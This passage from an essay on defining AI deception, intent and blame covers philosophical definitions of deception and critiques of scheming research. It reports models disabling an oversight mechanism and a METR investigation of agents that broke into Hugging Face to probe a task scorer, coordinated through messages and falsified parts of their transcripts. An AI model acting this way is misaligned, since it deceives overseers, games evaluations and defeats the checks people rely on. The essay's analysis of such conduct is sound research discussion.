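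A behaviourist can tell the two garrisons apart with a further test. If someone guarantees that the enemy won't attack, the first garrison retreats, because that now yields 3 points instead of 2. The second still defends, because it believes it is strong. Only the first defended to prevent an attack, so only the first meets the condition that deception be intentional. A lookup table could match either garrison's behaviour if it had a column for the guarantee.

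Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, a draft from 2026, argues that behavioural definitions don't consistently separate deception from error. In one of Thormann's examples, Mary's phone shows Tuesday when it is Monday. John mocks her for thinking it is Tuesday, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe her. Mary has caused a false belief, and she did so because his believing her would stop the mockery. By a minimal definition that the philosopher Leonard Dung proposed for AI, that is deception, although Mary was simply wrong. (Thormann acknowledges that Dung meant to define a basic capacity, and that Dung himself gives beliefs more weight in systems that have them.)

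This objection refutes definitions that leave out what the deceiver believes, but a behavioural definition can include belief. Ward and colleagues' definition includes a behavioural account of belief, and it gives the right answer about Mary if she would have admitted her mistake on learning that it was Monday.

Thormann proposes replacing beliefs and desires with simpler states called g-beliefs and g-desires. Their joint function is to cause behaviour that achieves what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. They must combine flexibly, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A thermostat with an adjustable target qualifies, because its reading and its target can vary separately. A system strategically deceives a listener if it causes the listener to hold a false belief that contradicts the system's own g-belief. It must do so because it g-desires that the listener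 hold the false belief and g-believes that its behaviour will bring this about.

The corridor's full table has no g-desires, because its goal never varies. But if its maker added a column with the settings "fetch" and "avoid", the robot would have g-desires for the same reason the thermostat does. Thormann's definition therefore doesn't exclude lookup tables in general, but it does exclude one whose entries were chosen at random and happened to be right, because the states must exist as a result of design, training or some other selection for what they do. To deceive strategically, a table would also need columns for what its listener believes.

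Tests have limits when a system can recognise them. If the deceiving garrison suspected that the guarantee was a trick, it would go on defending and behave just like the mistaken one. A behaviourist can reply that it would still retreat if it trusted the guarantee, so the definition still distinguishes the two garrisons. But an investigator who can't gain the garrison's trust would do better to read the reports on the commander's desk. Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions.

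### Apes, agents and motives

AI safety researchers worry about scheming, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Nobody had ruled out the simpler explanation that he made signs more or less at random until he got what he wanted.

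Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes and missing control conditions. In one experiment they describe, researchers told models to achieve their goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The models then received information that their developers wanted something different, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. A hidden aim could explain this, but so could obedience to a badly worded instruction. Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the instruction and checking whether the behaviour persists. Both behaviourists and mechanists need such comparisons, and Summerfield and colleagues ask for them because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

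Their paper came out a year before AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, ascribes a motive to the agents. It concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how an automated program would score their tasks, and that stealing the answers seemed less important.

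The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent to one another, so they could trace how the attack grew out of earlier joint projects to fool the scorer. The English judge described much the same evidence, which was what was done, what was said and the circumstances. Other agents acted on the messages, so the messages are more than declarations of intent.

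Before the attack, the agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers. This works like the test of guaranteeing an outcome, because if they had wanted only the answers, they would have had no reason to break in. But they believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, so they still had a reason to find out how it worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built that check. The agents' false belief therefore helps to explain the attack, which would seem pointless to someone who considered only how the scorer really worked.

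The evidence has weaknesses. Agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, though these passages were all small. METR also left much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

METR could reach its conclusion without establishing whether the models compared plans internally, but preventing a repeat requires more information. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The first question is about the agent's policy, and the second is about its training history.

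### Scoring intent from conduct

Two proposals from 2026 try to make ascriptions of intent more systematic. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features of its conduct:

- purpose, or how stable its objective is
- foresight of consequences
- volition, or how far it acts without prompting
- commitment over time
- coherence between means and ends

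The average places the system on one of five levels, and a higher level calls for closer human oversight. An imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score an estimated 3.0, which might justify requiring a lawyer to approve important clauses.

An average can hide a very low score on one feature. A system that scored 4 on everything except volition, where it scored 0, would average 3.2, more than the contract assistant, although it never started anything unprompted. Chiappetta and Mahari suggest safeguards for particular features, such as shortening a system's memory or limiting how far ahead it plans. The full table is a difficult case for that advice, because its maker removed all the planning and its conduct, and therefore its score, stayed the same as the planner's. Chiappetta and Mahari present the method as unvalidated and warn that systems might behave differently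 when someone is scoring them.

In *The structure of intentional action*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts also treat intent as a matter of degree, but they measure it with information theory and assume nothing about the system's goal. In their account, an action is more intentional when several responses were possible, the system resisted distractions, and its past actions help to predict the action. It is also more intentional when a combination of events in the environment predicts it but no single event does.

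A corridor of two cells shows how the last measure works. The robot and the parcel are each equally likely to be in either cell. The robot picks up the parcel if they share a cell and otherwise crosses to the other cell. Someone who knows only one of the two positions can only guess what the robot will do. Someone who knows both can predict it perfectly, so all the information about the robot's action, one bit, comes from the combination of the two positions.

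Pandžić and colleagues expect reflex agents to score low on this measure and agents that plan with a model to score high. Yet a four-row table would be enough to control this robot, and no system choosing between two actions can score more than one bit. The first measure has the opposite problem. It records how uncertain the action remains once an observer knows the environment, so the robot scores 0, while a robot that ignored the parcel and tossed a coin would score 1 bit. The researchers recognise that no measure is enough on its own, and they have not yet tested the set on real or simulated agents.

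### Blame

Suppose the parcel in the corridor belongs to a neighbour, and the robot takes it. On the usual account of moral responsibility, which Ashton sets out, someone is responsible for an outcome if she freely chose the action, the action caused the outcome, and she was aware of what she was doing. The table's rows record the parcel's location but not its owner, and the planner's calculations involve only points and steps, so it makes no sense to blame either of them for theft.

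A more sophisticated planner might represent ownership, predict the neighbour's distress and take the parcel anyway. If somebody copied its answers into a table, the table would take the parcel in the same circumstances without weighing the neighbour's loss. If people blame someone for giving too little weight to others, the planner might deserve blame but the table would not. The process behind an action therefore matters more for blame than for prediction.

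Shouting at the robot would be blame only if the robot could understand it as a complaint about how it had treated someone. Changing the robot's behaviour is not enough, though someone might argue that this is the point of blame. If the table had columns for complaints, the robot could return the parcel when the neighbour shouted and leave the next one alone. But a switch marked "leave parcels alone" would also change its behaviour, and nobody thinks that flicking a switch blames the robot.

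Responsibility may pass to the people behind the robot. An owner who sets it to steal is guilty in the same way as someone who steals with any other tool. The case is harder if nobody intended the theft. In many legal systems a person can be guilty of helping with somebody else's crime, but a robot cannot legally commit a crime, so nobody can be guilty of helping it. Chiappetta and Mahari warn that everyone involved can then escape responsibility. The developer may lack the required state of mind, and the user may be too far from the decision.

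Anyone can read a 50-row table in a few minutes and see that the robot takes every parcel it can reach. An owner who never looked may therefore be negligent, and one who looked and switched it on anyway may be reckless. If the table is too long for anyone to read, or the robot runs on a large neural network, the owner can more plausibly say that she didn't know.

Deciding that the robot has intent wouldn't by itself make anyone pay for the parcel. The programmer of the planner, the person who copied its answers and the owner could all still truthfully say that they never meant the robot to steal. But under strict liability the neighbour has to prove only the harm, so a court could order the owner to pay without deciding what the robot intended, or whether it could intend anything.
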